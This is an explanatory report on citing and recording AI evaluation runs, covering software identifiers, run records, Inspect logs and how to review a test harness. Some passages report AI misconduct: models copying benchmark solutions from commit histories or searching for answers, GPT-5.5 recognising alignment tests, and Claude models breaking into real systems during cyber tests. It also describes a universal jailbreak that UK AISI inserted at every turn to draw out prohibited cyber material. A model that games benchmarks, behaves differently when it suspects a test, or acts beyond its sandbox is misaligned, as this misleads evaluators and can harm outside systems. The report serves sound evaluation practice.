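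Software can be accessible without being free or public. For commercial software, Smith and colleagues accept a product number or an explanation of how to buy it. A laboratory can therefore cite a private harness by an internal version number and state who may inspect it. Smith and colleagues also recommend citing a paper about the software as well as the software if the authors ask for this or if the paper contains results that matter to the work.

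Under the principles, authors decide which software to cite. For a safety score, a reasonable test is whether a different version of the software could have changed the result. By that test, authors would cite the judge model but not the text editor used to write the prompts.

### Citation files, DOIs and commit hashes

The simplest tool is a citation file, a short text file in the repository that contains the reference its authors want others to use. The usual format, CITATION.cff, has labelled fields for details such as title, authors and version, so that reference managers can read it. However, a citation file can leave out the details that identify a version. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a catalogue entry for the Inspect framework, reproduces the framework's citation file as it stood at the time. It gives a title, an author, a licence and a release date of 10 May 2024, but no version, DOI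 or commit. The catalogue listed 128 published versions of Inspect by then, and anyone copying the reference would have cited them all the same way.

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is the kind of permanent number that journals give to papers. A developer can get one for software by uploading a release to an archive such as Zenodo, which keeps a copy of the files and registers a DOI that leads to a page describing them. Zenodo issues one DOI for each release and another for all releases together. The DOI for all releases helps count how many papers used a program, but someone repeating a result needs the DOI for the release that produced it.

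A DOI identifies only what the developer uploaded. Zenodo classes its record for Inspect, *Inspect AI* (2024), as software, but the only file in it is an 84-kilobyte PDF of a white paper. A citation of that record would have a permanent identifier but would not identify any version of the code.

Developers who use Git, the standard version-control program, can also cite a commit. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a 40-character string that it calculates from the files and their history. Published version numbers can be too coarse for evaluations. Inspect Evals gives each task a version such as 3-A, in which the number goes up when a change could make scores non-comparable and the letter goes up when the way of calling the task changes. Many commits can share one task version, and the number depends on a developer noticing that a change could affect scores. The package version is even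 less informative about whether scores are comparable, because under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* a fix to a scorer counts as a patch, the smallest kind of release.

A commit hash lets a reader install the exact code with a single command. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* shows this with MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. It compares GPT-4o's results on version 4-B with those on the older 3-A, which was installed by searching the history for the commit that introduced 4-B and using the commit before it. GPT-4o beat the median competitor in 59.1% of competitions on 4-B and 45.5% on 3-A. The guide attributes the difference to a longer time limit in 4-B. That is plausible, but each figure has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance could also explain it. Even if it does, someone who tested one model on 3-A and a newer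 one on 4-B could mistake the effect of the longer time limit for an improvement in the model.

Smith and colleagues nevertheless recommend citing a DOI. They accept a commit hash with a repository address only when the software has no DOI or the author ran an unreleased version. They point out that developers can overwrite a repository's history, move the repository to another system or delete it, and that the commit may not be the version the developers want cited.

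For safety evaluations, the fallback of citing a commit hash will often be the better choice. Evaluators frequently run code from between releases, and a reader who wants to know where a score came from needs the code that ran, whether or not its developers consider it presentable. The objections about deleted and overwritten history are serious, but they concern where the code is kept. If a developer overwrites a commit, the old hash still identifies the old code, but the reader has to find that code somewhere else.

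### How a SWHID identifies code

The Software Hash Identifier (SWHID) builds on this property. It began as the labelling system of Software Heritage, a project that archives public source code. It became an ISO standard on 23 April 2025, according to Software Heritage's *One Year of SWHID as the ISO/IEC 18670 International Standard* (2026). Anyone can calculate a SWHID from the code itself by following the steps in SWHID's *Core identifiers*.

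Take a prompt file that contains only the words "version 1" and a line break, which makes ten bytes. The calculation starts by putting a short header in front of the text: the word "blob", a space, the number 10 and a zero byte. SHA-1, a hash function, then turns the whole sequence into 40 characters. With a prefix to show that it refers to the contents of a file, the identifier is:

`swh:1:cnt:83baae61804e65cc73a7201a7252750c76066a30`

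If someone changes the 1 to a 2, the file is still ten bytes long, but the identifier becomes:

`swh:1:cnt:1f7a7a472abf3dd9643fd615f6da379c4acb3e3a`

The file's name is first used in the next step, which identifies the directory. This step lists everything in the directory in a fixed order, with each item's access rights, name and hash, then puts a header in front of the list and applies SHA-1 again. The list includes the prompt file's hash, so the changed character gives the directory a new identifier. The directory above it lists that identifier, so its own identifier changes too, and so on up to the top of the project.

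A commit's identifier, which starts with `swh:1:rev:`, is computed from the hash of the top directory, the hashes of the preceding commits, the names of the author and committer, the dates and the message. Two commits can therefore contain identical files and still have different identifiers. To find out whether two laboratories ran the same files, a reviewer should compare the directory identifiers, which start with `swh:1:dir:`. This also saves work in a large collection, because if the MASK directory has the same identifier in two commits, its files are identical even if other evaluations have changed. The reviewer would still have to check any shared code that MASK calls from outside that directory.

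Git currently uses the same hash calculation as SWHIDs, so an author can turn a commit hash into a SWHID by adding the prefix `swh:1:rev:`, though the specification does not guarantee that this will remain true. An author can also add qualifiers that point to a file or certain lines in the cited commit, which takes the reader straight to a disputed prompt or scoring rule. Software Heritage's *persistent identifiers* recommends including as many qualifiers as possible.

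A DOI's characters don't show what it refers to, so readers rely on a registry to keep it linked to the right web page and on the archive to keep the right files there. A SWHID needs no registry, because anyone with a copy of the code, even one from an untrusted source, can recompute the SWHID and check whether it matches.

A SWHID identifies code but does not provide a copy of it. *Information technology — SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* leaves the task of obtaining one outside the standard. If every copy is lost, the identifier cannot recover the code, so authors should archive the code as well as cite the hash. SWHIDs also rely on SHA-1, and cryptographers have constructed pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A SWHID therefore protects very well against accidental mix-ups but less well against an author who sets out to deceive.

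### A full citation for one score

Suppose an author runs MASK in November 2026 and reports that a model was honest in 62% of cases. The harness came from several places, and the reference list needs an entry for each. In the entries below, words in capitals stand for values the author would copy from the run.

- *Benchmark paper:* Ren, R., and 15 others (2025). The MASK Benchmark: Disentangling Honesty from Accuracy in AI Systems.
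- *Evaluation code:* Scott-Simmons and Inspect Evals contributors (2026). MASK, task version 5-E. Software, source code. GitHub repository UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_evals, directory src/inspect_evals/mask, swh:1:rev:CODE-HASH.
- *Framework:* UK AI Security Institute (2026). Inspect AI, version 0.3.287. Software, released 31 October 2026. GitHub repository UKGovernmentBEIS/inspect_ai, swh:1:rev:FRAMEWORK-HASH.
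- *Dataset:* Center for AI Safety (2025). MASK. Hugging Face dataset cais/MASK, revision DATA-HASH. Access on request.
- *Judge models:* OpenAI. gpt-4o, snapshot SNAPSHOT-DATE, for yes-or-no statements, and o3-mini, snapshot SNAPSHOT-DATE, for numerical ones. Accessed through OpenAI's API on RUN-DATES.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) explains what the test is supposed to measure. It argues that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, so a model can seem more honest because it knows more. MASK instead asks for the model's belief under neutral conditions and compares it with what the model says under pressure. The code entry credits the contributor whom Inspect Evals lists for its version of MASK. Copying the package's general metadata would have credited only the UK AI Security Institute, although a non-profit, Generality Labs, now maintains the collection.

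The judges need their own entry because the code identifies them only as "gpt-4o" and "o3-mini". A provider can point these names at newer models, so the entry should give dated snapshot names, which stay fixed. The sentence that reports the score of the model under test should also give that model's dated name. Smith and colleagues intended their principles to cover software available only as a service, and they recommend citing a version even if nobody can still obtain it.

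Now compare a citation of the kind that appears in many papers: "We measured honesty with MASK (Ren et al., 2025), using Inspect." Everything in it is true, but a reader could not recover the following:

- **The program.** MASK's authors published their own code, to which *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* links. Other people can run that code, or run Inspect Evals' version, or write a new one for Inspect. Inspect Evals' *MASK* reports an honesty score of 57.9% for GPT-4.1 on 300 items, while the public leaderboard had 51.1% on the full set. The different items may explain much of that gap, but without knowing the program a reader can't begin to investigate.
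- **The scoring rules.** The task's comparability number went from 2 to 5 between 26 March and 7 April 2026. One change affected how the code decides whether a model holds a consistent belief. Another stopped the code from wrongly lowering the accuracy score when it had no belief to assess.
- **The framework version.** Eleven versions of Inspect came out between 6 and 31 October 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026), one fixed two scorers that gave full marks when the expected answer became blank after clean-up. The next changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and the changelog warns that scores may shift. Neither change is likely to affect MASK, which has text prompts and judge models, but a reader needs the version number to work that out.
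- **The judges.** Users can replace both default judges with one option each, and the documentation shows how to do it with Claude 3.5 Haiku. MASK's authors found that their automated judges agreed with people on 86.4% of 150 examples. That figure says nothing about a different judge.
- **The test items.** The reader doesn't know which revision of the dataset the author downloaded.

Adding a date would not have been enough to fix this citation, because the dates in MASK's changelog don't all follow the order of the version numbers. Version 5-D is dated 27 March, but version 5-C is dated 7 April.

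Even the full citation leaves out some details a reader needs to repeat the run, such as the settings and the number of items. Those belong in the run record.

Citing five entries per score need not make reference lists too long, even for a report on a new model, which may include dozens of benchmarks, because most of the entries are shared. If an author runs 30 evaluations from one commit of Inspect Evals, one entry for the collection and one for the framework cover all of them, and the evaluations may also share a judge. Each benchmark then adds its paper and its dataset. Smith and colleagues also ask publishers not to count software references against page limits. If a publisher refuses, the author can put the details in a table or an archived file and cite that.

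### How a careful citation can still go wrong

A commit hash identifies the code that the author committed, which may differ from the code that the author ran. Suppose a researcher rewords one prompt because a model keeps answering in the wrong format, runs the evaluation and never commits the change. The citation looks correct but leads to the old prompt, and a reader who gets a different score has no way to find out why. Researchers can prevent this by running `git status` before the evaluation, committing any changes it lists and publishing that commit.

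Dependencies, the other packages that a program needs, can change even when the cited code does not. The package information in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) lists 15 basic dependencies and gives an exact version for only one. For Inspect itself, it specifies version 0.3.285 or later. Someone who installs the same release of Inspect Evals next year may get a much newer framework, with different scorers and prompt handling. This flexibility is sensible in a package that has to work alongside others, but it means the hash of the evaluation code does not determine the rest of the harness. Authors can record the exact version of every installed package by committing a lock file with the code.

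The same thing happens with test items that the harness downloads at the start of a run. Inspect's function for loading Hugging Face datasets has an optional revision setting, which can be a specific commit or a branch name such as "main", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect ai.dataset*. A branch name refers to the latest upload, so if the dataset's owner corrects an answer key, two people can run identical code on different tests. An author who finished a run without fixing the revision can still look up which one the harness downloaded if the copy is still on the computer.

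A fork is a copy of a repository that someone else develops separately, as a laboratory might do to add its own agent scaffold. Both repositories contain the same commits with the same hashes up to the point of separation, but a citation that combines the original's address with a later commit from the fork may send readers to a repository that does not include that commit. The author should cite the fork, since that is the code that ran. Readers can then compare the two versions file by file to see what the laboratory changed. Smith and colleagues compare citing a fork to citing a paper that builds on earlier work and cites its predecessors.

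Finally, the repository may disappear. Owners close accounts, rename organisations and make public projects private. Inspect's repository belongs to an account named after the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the UK government abolished in 2023. The address still works, but it depends on somebody continuing to maintain that account. If it fails, the link will no longer lead to the code, but a reader with a SWHID can still look for it in Software Heritage or ask anyone who kept a copy. Authors can ask Software Heritage to archive a public repository, ideally before publication, while the cited commit is certain to exist.

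## Recording the run: what the code alone does not show

The hashes in the MASK citation let a reader retrieve the author's code but not reconstruct the author's run. In Inspect, whoever starts an evaluation chooses the model, the randomness of its output, its reasoning effort and its token limit, often through command-line options. The repository may not record these choices. Changing only the reasoning effort moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC Prize's standard setup by 45 points, so the same commit can produce very different results.

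The missing information belongs in a run record, the stored account of one evaluation run. It contains the code version, model version, prompts, settings, outputs and scores.

### What can change while the code stays the same

Sampling settings control how the model picks each token. The best known is temperature, which researchers often set to zero in the hope of getting the same answer every time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the EU, warns in its July 2026 guide *Best Practice* that outputs still vary at temperature zero. One cause is that providers process requests in batches, which can change how the computer rounds numbers and therefore which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. A complete record lets a reader rule out differences in the settings, but it does not guarantee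 identical outputs.

The provider can also affect results, particularly for models with public weights, which several companies may host. One host may store the weights at lower precision than another to save memory, or accept less text at a time. The network also lists software bugs and badly configured chat formats among the faults that can weaken a hosted model without any visible error. It recommends comparing a small early run with published scores and investigating any large gap.

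Token budgets and repeated attempts affect what a score means for risk. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attack works in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, one success would cost an attacker $400 on average. A reader who knows only the success rate might dismiss the threat.

The record of a run has to state which safeguards (the filters and monitors that a developer puts around a model) were on and how the testers tried to get past them. OpenAI describes a UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test of the safeguards on GPT-5.5, in which experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many requests. They then used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted the pattern at every turn, which drew out prohibited material across the malicious cyber queries that OpenAI had supplied.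 Someone who sent the model the same queries without the jailbreak might have seen mostly refusals.

Prompts and judge models can change in the same way. An author may load a system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before each item, from a file outside the repository. A judge has its own version, prompt and sampling settings, and each can affect its verdicts.

### The fields of a run record

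The table shows a completed record for the hypothetical MASK run of November 2026, in which a model was honest in 62% of cases. The values are invented, and words in capitals are placeholders for hashes and dated names.

| Field | Example | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Final run, to compare two models' honesty | A reader can't tell it from a debugging run |
| Code | Inspect Evals commit CODE-HASH, MASK 5-E; Inspect 0.3.287; no uncommitted changes | Several sets of scoring rules could have produced the score |
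| Model | MODEL-SNAPSHOT | The name may now lead to a newer model |
| Provider and time | Developer's own API, 14 November 2026, 09:10 to 11:45 UTC | Nobody can check for a weaker host or a fault that day |
| Prompts | MASK's own templates; no added system prompt | A reader can't separate the model's tendencies from the effect of instructions |
| Sampling | Temperature 1; up to 4,096 output tokens | A re-run may be more random, or may cut answers short |
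| Reasoning effort | Medium | A re-run may test a much stronger or weaker setting |
| Budget | One attempt per item, no tools | A reader can't tell one success in one try from one in ten |
| Safeguards | Standard API filters on; no jailbreak | A refusal could come from the model or from a filter |
| Test items | Dataset revision DATA-HASH; 300 items, with a list of their identifiers | Two people may run different tests |
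| Judges | JUDGE-SNAPSHOTS, with default prompts | A change of judge can look like a change in the model |
| Failures and totals | Four network errors, each re-run once; 186 of 300 honest | Dropped runs may have raised or lowered the score |
| Outputs | Log file with all replies and verdicts | Nobody can re-score the run |

The record should also cover the settings that the author tried and rejected. Suppose a researcher tests 20 prompts on the same 100 items, and the model has a 50% chance of passing each item with every prompt. The best prompt will score about 59% on average, by luck. If the researcher reports only that run, readers can't tell that the score is about nine points too high, even if they have a perfect record of the run's settings.

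The network recommends splitting the items into separate groups to prevent this. Evaluators explore with two to five items, adjust prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the items, and use the remaining 20 to 30% only for the reported score. These shares are rules of thumb, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning. Evaluators should also record each change, why they made it and how the results changed.

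### What existing guidance asks for

Governments, developers and researchers have published advice on reporting evaluations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary. STREAM, a standard researchers proposed in 2025, covers what developers should disclose about dangerous-capability tests in their reports on new models, starting with chemical and biological risks. In the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter sets requirements for evaluations.

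| Guidance | Main audience | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Technical staff who evaluate AI systems | Nobody |
| International Network, July 2026 | Outside evaluators | Nobody |
| OpenAI's list, May 2026 | Outside evaluators and standards bodies | Nobody, though OpenAI can set conditions for evaluators it works with |
| STREAM, 2025 | Developers who write reports on new models | Nobody |
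| EU code, Appendix 3 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers that sign the safety chapter |

NIST does not appear to have finalized its draft of AI 800-2. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, and the network's guide, published in July, still linked to the January draft. In early December, NIST's list of updates included a newer draft on evaluating uplift (how much AI adds to what people can do), but no final AI 800-2.

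The draft covers automated benchmarks, from choosing a test to reporting results. The network's guide builds on it and gives the clearest instructions on what to record. Evaluators should record the model version, provider, commit hash, inference settings, prompt templates and scoring configuration. They should also keep full logs of the model's work and the judge's verdicts, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run.

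OpenAI's list gives more help with interpreting a score. It covers what claim the test supports, what budget the model had, and how the evaluators looked for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test. If they confirmed any such cases, they should explain how this changed the score. But the list has no item on recording a commit hash or keeping the logs, and it allows omissions for security or confidentiality. Authors who want others to be able to check their work should combine OpenAI's list with the network's.

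The network's formal scope excludes refusal tests, agent evaluations and tests of how a model tends to behave, which together make up much of safety testing. The MASK example would also be excluded, because MASK measures a tendency to lie. The network notes that many of its practices also suit agent evaluations, and its advice on records seems to apply easily to the other excluded tests. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members plan further guidance with particular attention to agents.

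The EU code has the most legal weight. Its Appendix 3 requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the network notes. Signing the code is voluntary for developers, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, whether or not they have signed the code. Neither the code nor the Act directly requires an independent academic or non-profit evaluator to publish a run record.

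STREAM addresses the report that readers see. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares STREAM with 14 other tools and standards and classifies it as a partial framework for reporting that does not define a data format for individual runs. A developer could therefore follow STREAM and still keep logs in a form that outsiders can't easily use.

### How complete public records are

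Reuel and colleagues also built Evaluation Cards, a system that collects published results and flags what is missing from them. They first searched for work from 2020 to 2025 on evaluation practices and reporting standards, and kept 52 of the 748 candidate papers. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from those papers and sorted them, with high agreement. The team then arranged the recommendations by stage of an evaluation: design, preparation, execution, later access and maintenance, and publication.

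Between February and April 2026, the team interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about what they needed to know before relying on a score. The abstract reports ten interviews, but the participant table lists twelve. Nearly all the technical evaluators raised reproducibility, while everyone in policy wanted to know whether the developer or an outsider had reported the result. The interviewers found participants through their own contacts, mostly in North America, so other users may have different priorities.

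Evaluators often ignore new forms and checklists, so Reuel and colleagues had software fill in the cards from existing sources. Data on runs comes from Every Eval Ever, a shared collection that accepts results from Inspect, HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. A language model compiles benchmark descriptions from papers and repositories, and public catalogues supply details about models. Other software matches different names for the same model or test. By June 2026 the system held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

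The team divided these results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, then checked whether each one reported the minimum settings needed to repeat it. These were the temperature and maximum output length for all tests, plus an evaluation plan and limits for agent tests. At least one of these details was missing in 96.5% of cases, and no agent result included either the plan or the limits.

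Developers' own entries were the least complete. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where the collection had results from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures describe the collection, which may lack details that the original reports contain. For example, a developer might state the temperature in a long PDF, while the collection holds only a number copied from a leaderboard. But the minimum is very low. It doesn't include a commit hash, so many of the 3.5% of results that pass would probably still be hard to repeat.

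Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, or three of 28 fields. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a machine-written description in the system. Among the benchmarks on which people had tested GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore mainly reflects the lack of descriptions in the system for most benchmarks, which may be well documented elsewhere.

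Outside checks are rare in the collection. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. In 181 cases, two or more organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, GPT-5's scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

Some of these differences may come from confused names. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. The system also matched only 77.4% of a sample of benchmark names correctly. If each run record included the exact model and dataset, a reader could tell which differences were real disagreements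 and which came from confused names.

One record that Reuel and colleagues print illustrates what readers normally have to work with. The company Writer tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and reported an accuracy of 84.3%, which corresponds to 167 correct answers. The record includes the name and version of Writer's harness, the copy of the dataset, the serving software and the time of the run, but its section for generation settings is empty. A reader would need the log to find out which 31 questions the harness marked wrong and whether it misread some correct answers.

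### What an Inspect log stores

Inspect writes a log of every evaluation by default. Since version 0.3.46, these logs have used a compressed format called .eval. UK AISI provides commands to convert them to JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read.

The log begins with the task and its version, the model, the chosen settings, the dataset and the version of Inspect. If the code is in a Git repository, Inspect adds the commit. For each repetition of each item, the log contains the input, the expected answer, the messages to and from the model, any tool calls and their results, the final output, the number of tokens, any errors and the score. A scorer can attach an explanation, which for a judge model is usually the text of its verdict. The log also contains the overall results and the start and finish times.

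Even a careful citation can be misleading if the run used uncommitted changes. The log contains the prompt that the model received, so a reviewer can compare it with the prompt in the cited code.

Full logs also allow re-scoring. In spring 2026, the maintainers of MASK corrected the rule for deciding whether a model holds a consistent belief. After a correction like this, an author with the log can use Inspect's scoring command to apply the new rule to the 300 stored sets of replies. The judge models may have to run again, but the tested model does not, so re-scoring works even if the provider has withdrawn it. An author who kept only the 62% would have to repeat the whole evaluation. A reader with the log can also recalculate the average with crashed runs dropped or counted as failures, or have people grade a sample of replies and compare their verdicts with the judge's.

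Reading the transcripts can reveal that the test itself went wrong. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes UK AISI's methods, explains that a pass rate can hide software bugs that made a task impossible, and that it does not show how much better the model might do with more work on its setup. For quality control, UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires developers of an evaluation to supply an Inspect log as evidence that a person or a leading model can complete at least one item. They must also run the evaluation on a leading model and check the logs by hand for API errors and broken tools.

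Automatic logging still leaves gaps. Inspect does not normally preserve the files that an agent leaves in its test environment, so evaluators who want to re-score a test like Terminal-Bench have to save them separately. Inspect also can't record what the model provider hides. For some evaluations, OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning traces, which Apollo used to find that GPT-5.5 often recognised an alignment test. An evaluator with ordinary API access might have logged the same correct answers and missed this.

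The author therefore has to write some fields by hand, such as the purpose of the run, the provider's safeguards, the settings the author tried and abandoned, and the reason for leaving out any failed run. This is best done on the day of the run, since people soon forget why they stopped a run halfway.

### Storage, privacy and harmful transcripts

Text is cheap to store. A token is roughly four characters of English, so a run with a budget of 100 million tokens would produce at most about 400 megabytes of text before compression. The real figure is usually much lower, because an agent's budget counts the same history each time the model rereads it. Storing 400 megabytes costs about a cent a month at ordinary cloud prices, far less than the model calls. Saved test environments can need far more space. A copy of a virtual machine can take up tens of gigabytes, so a few hundred attempts could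 need several terabytes. Saving only the files that the scorer examines will often be enough for re-scoring.

Reading the logs takes much more work than storing them, and nobody can read them all closely. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues note that AI systems produce a large volume of logs. They suggest using keyword searches to find refusals and language models to scan transcripts for cheating. They advise evaluators to check the scanning models against human labels on a representative sample.

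Logs can expose personal details when test items come from real conversations, when human testers take part, or when an agent with internet access copies them from a web page. Tool calls can also contain passwords or API keys, which would let a reader of the log into the evaluator's systems. Evaluators can reduce the risk by giving agents temporary passwords and removing personal details before they share a log. They should mark each removal so that a reviewer doesn't mistake a gap in the transcript for something the model did.

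The most informative transcripts from safety evaluations may be dangerous to publish. A record of a successful jailbreak contains both the method and the prohibited answer. Publishing transcripts can also spoil a test, because later models may train on the questions and solutions. According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold sensitive details such as chemical, biological or cyber datasets and insights into jailbreaks.

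These are good reasons not to publish some logs, but weaker reasons to delete them. An evaluator who keeps a restricted log can still correct a scoring error or show the transcripts to a trusted reviewer. The evaluator can also publish a table with each item's identifier, verdict, token count and error status, but none of the text. Readers could use the table to recalculate the average, see how much crashed runs affect it and compare two models item by item, though they could not check whether the judge's verdicts were right.

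## Reading the harness: what to check and in what order

Few reviewers have time to read every line of a harness, so it works better to settle what the score is meant to prove, follow a test item through the code from the prompt to the final percentage, and then read transcripts of the attempts most likely to mislead. The order matters because a fault in an early step can look like a fault in a later one, or like a weakness in the model. If a prompt leaves out a detail that the scorer checks, for example, the scorer rejects correct answers and the model seems less able than it is.

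### The claim

OpenAI's playbook recommends a different harness for each of three kinds of claim. The table lists these recommendations and adds how a reviewer could treat refusals.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What a refusal means |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do at its best | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably build, including tools and budget | Missing evidence, since the model might have managed the task |
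| Which of several models is better | The same tasks, scoring and budget for all, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance | A failure or a missing result, by one stated rule for every model |
| How well a safeguard resists misuse | The strongest attack that the assumed attacker could carry out | A success for the safeguard |

A harness can suit one claim and be wrong for another, as the two ARC-AGI-3 setups showed. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 does better on simulated computer networks when the harness condenses the history of a long task, so a low score from a harness without this feature would be poor evidence that GPT-5.5 cannot carry out an attack. OpenAI recommends calling a score a lower bound if performance is still rising at the largest budget tested. Safeguard tests can also overstate the risk by giving an attack a budget that no real attacker has.

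OpenAI offers its own Codex as an example of a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. OpenAI's models did much better with Codex than with Terminus-2, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that rival models benefit as much.

The playbook leaves out claims about how a model tends to behave, such as whether it lies under pressure, which MASK measures. A more forceful prompt isn't always a better test of these claims, because enough pressure may produce behaviour that rarely occurs in normal use. The reviewer has to compare the test situation with the one in the claim and look for signs that the model recognised the test.

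Before opening the code, it helps to write the claim down in one sentence that includes the budget and the safeguards. "The model cannot carry out this attack" needs much stronger evidence than "the model failed in ten attempts with a basic scaffold".

### The prompts as the model received them

The reviewer should read prompts in the log as well as the template in the code. A few are enough to start with, including the longest, which is the most likely to have been cut off by a length limit. For each prompt, the reviewer should check whether someone who had only that prompt could know everything the scorer requires.

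The tests in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, call each function by a particular name, but the prompts often did not give that name, so a correct program that used a different one could fail. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, reran the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B with the names supplied, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12% to 79%. The two figures come from different sets of answers, but chance could not plausibly explain a 67-point gap. Anyone could have spotted the problem by comparing one prompt with its test, without running a model.

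### Tools and the test environment

An environment can lack something the agent needs, such as the software package that Z.ai found missing in Terminal-Bench. The reviewer can test for this by running each tool by hand and checking that the reference solution works in a fresh copy of the environment.

It can also contain something the agent should not have. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of coding tasks from real software projects, and a project's commit history may include the developers' own solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from these histories. Internet access creates the same problem. NIST describes how the evaluation company Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up benchmark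 answers.

In cyber evaluations, the reviewer should also check the agent's permissions and network connections. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The models might have succeeded without it, but only runs with the intended access can show how often they would.

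A configuration fault can also do harm outside the test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two of its outside testing partners had also found incidents of a model acting outside the intended boundaries.

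A reviewer can look for both kinds of fault before any model runs. They can list the accounts and permissions the agent starts with and compare them with the written design. They can also try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. If the design specifies no internet access and the connection works, the evaluation should not start.

### Answer extraction

Next, the reviewer checks where the harness reads the answer from and what it does if the answer is missing. Ghosh's (2026) Hugging Face guide, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, works through an example from a physics laboratory. An agent receives a Raman spectrum, a graph of how a sample scatters laser light, and fits curves to its peaks. In graphene, the relative size of two peaks indicates how many defects the sample has. The agent must save its results in a file for the scorer to read.

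PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of Hugging Face's guide, reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times on the guide's test set of eight artificial spectra, with three attempts at each. Eleven of those failures had no results file, and only two involved a wrong fit. This became clear from reading the transcripts, because the score alone did not show it.

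The model therefore passed 46% of all attempts (11 of 24) and 85% of those in which it produced a file (11 of 13). A laboratory that wants to use an agent for this job should care about the lower figure, because it can't use an analysis it doesn't receive. The higher figure is better evidence of whether the model can fit a spectrum, although the attempts with missing files might have been the harder ones. Before choosing between the figures, a reviewer needs to know why the files were missing. The model may have failed to save its work, run out of time, or saved the file somewhere the scorer did not look.

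### The scorer

Reading scoring code is useful, but feeding it answers whose correct verdict is already known is often quicker. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, includes such "control submissions" among the quality checks for agent benchmarks. Four are worth trying on almost any scorer:

- the reference solution, which should pass;
- an empty or missing answer, which should fail;
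- a correct answer in an unusual but permitted form, which should pass;
- a shortcut that gives a believable result without doing the task, which should fail.

The Raman example shows the value of the last one. The guide tried a script that read the height of each peak straight from the graph and did no fitting. It matched the expected defect ratio on all eight tasks, so a scorer that looked only at the ratio would have given it 100%. The guide then added a check of the fitted values for each peak, which blocked the shortcut. The weakness was found before any models were tested, when it was still easy to fix.

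#### Tests that reject good answers or accept bad ones

Many tasks in a large benchmark can have faulty scoring. In SWE-Bench Pro, a model makes a change to a software project, and its change must pass the tests that came with the developers' own version. Developers write such tests to check their own work, so the tests can depend on details that another good solution would handle differently.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the project's code and environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers examined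 each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the AI's analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1%.

There were four main types of fault. Some tests demanded details that the prompt did not mention. Some prompts left out whole requirements, and others pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. The first three types tend to lower scores. The fourth, tests that covered too little of the requested change, raised scores by letting incomplete work pass.

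OpenAI gives no corrected scores, but the figures show that models passed some of the broken tasks as well as failing others. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were sound by the first count, and 482 by the engineers' count, so at least 56 passes must have been on broken tasks by the first count, and at least 105 by the second. Some of these may be incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated detail or seen the original solution in its training data.

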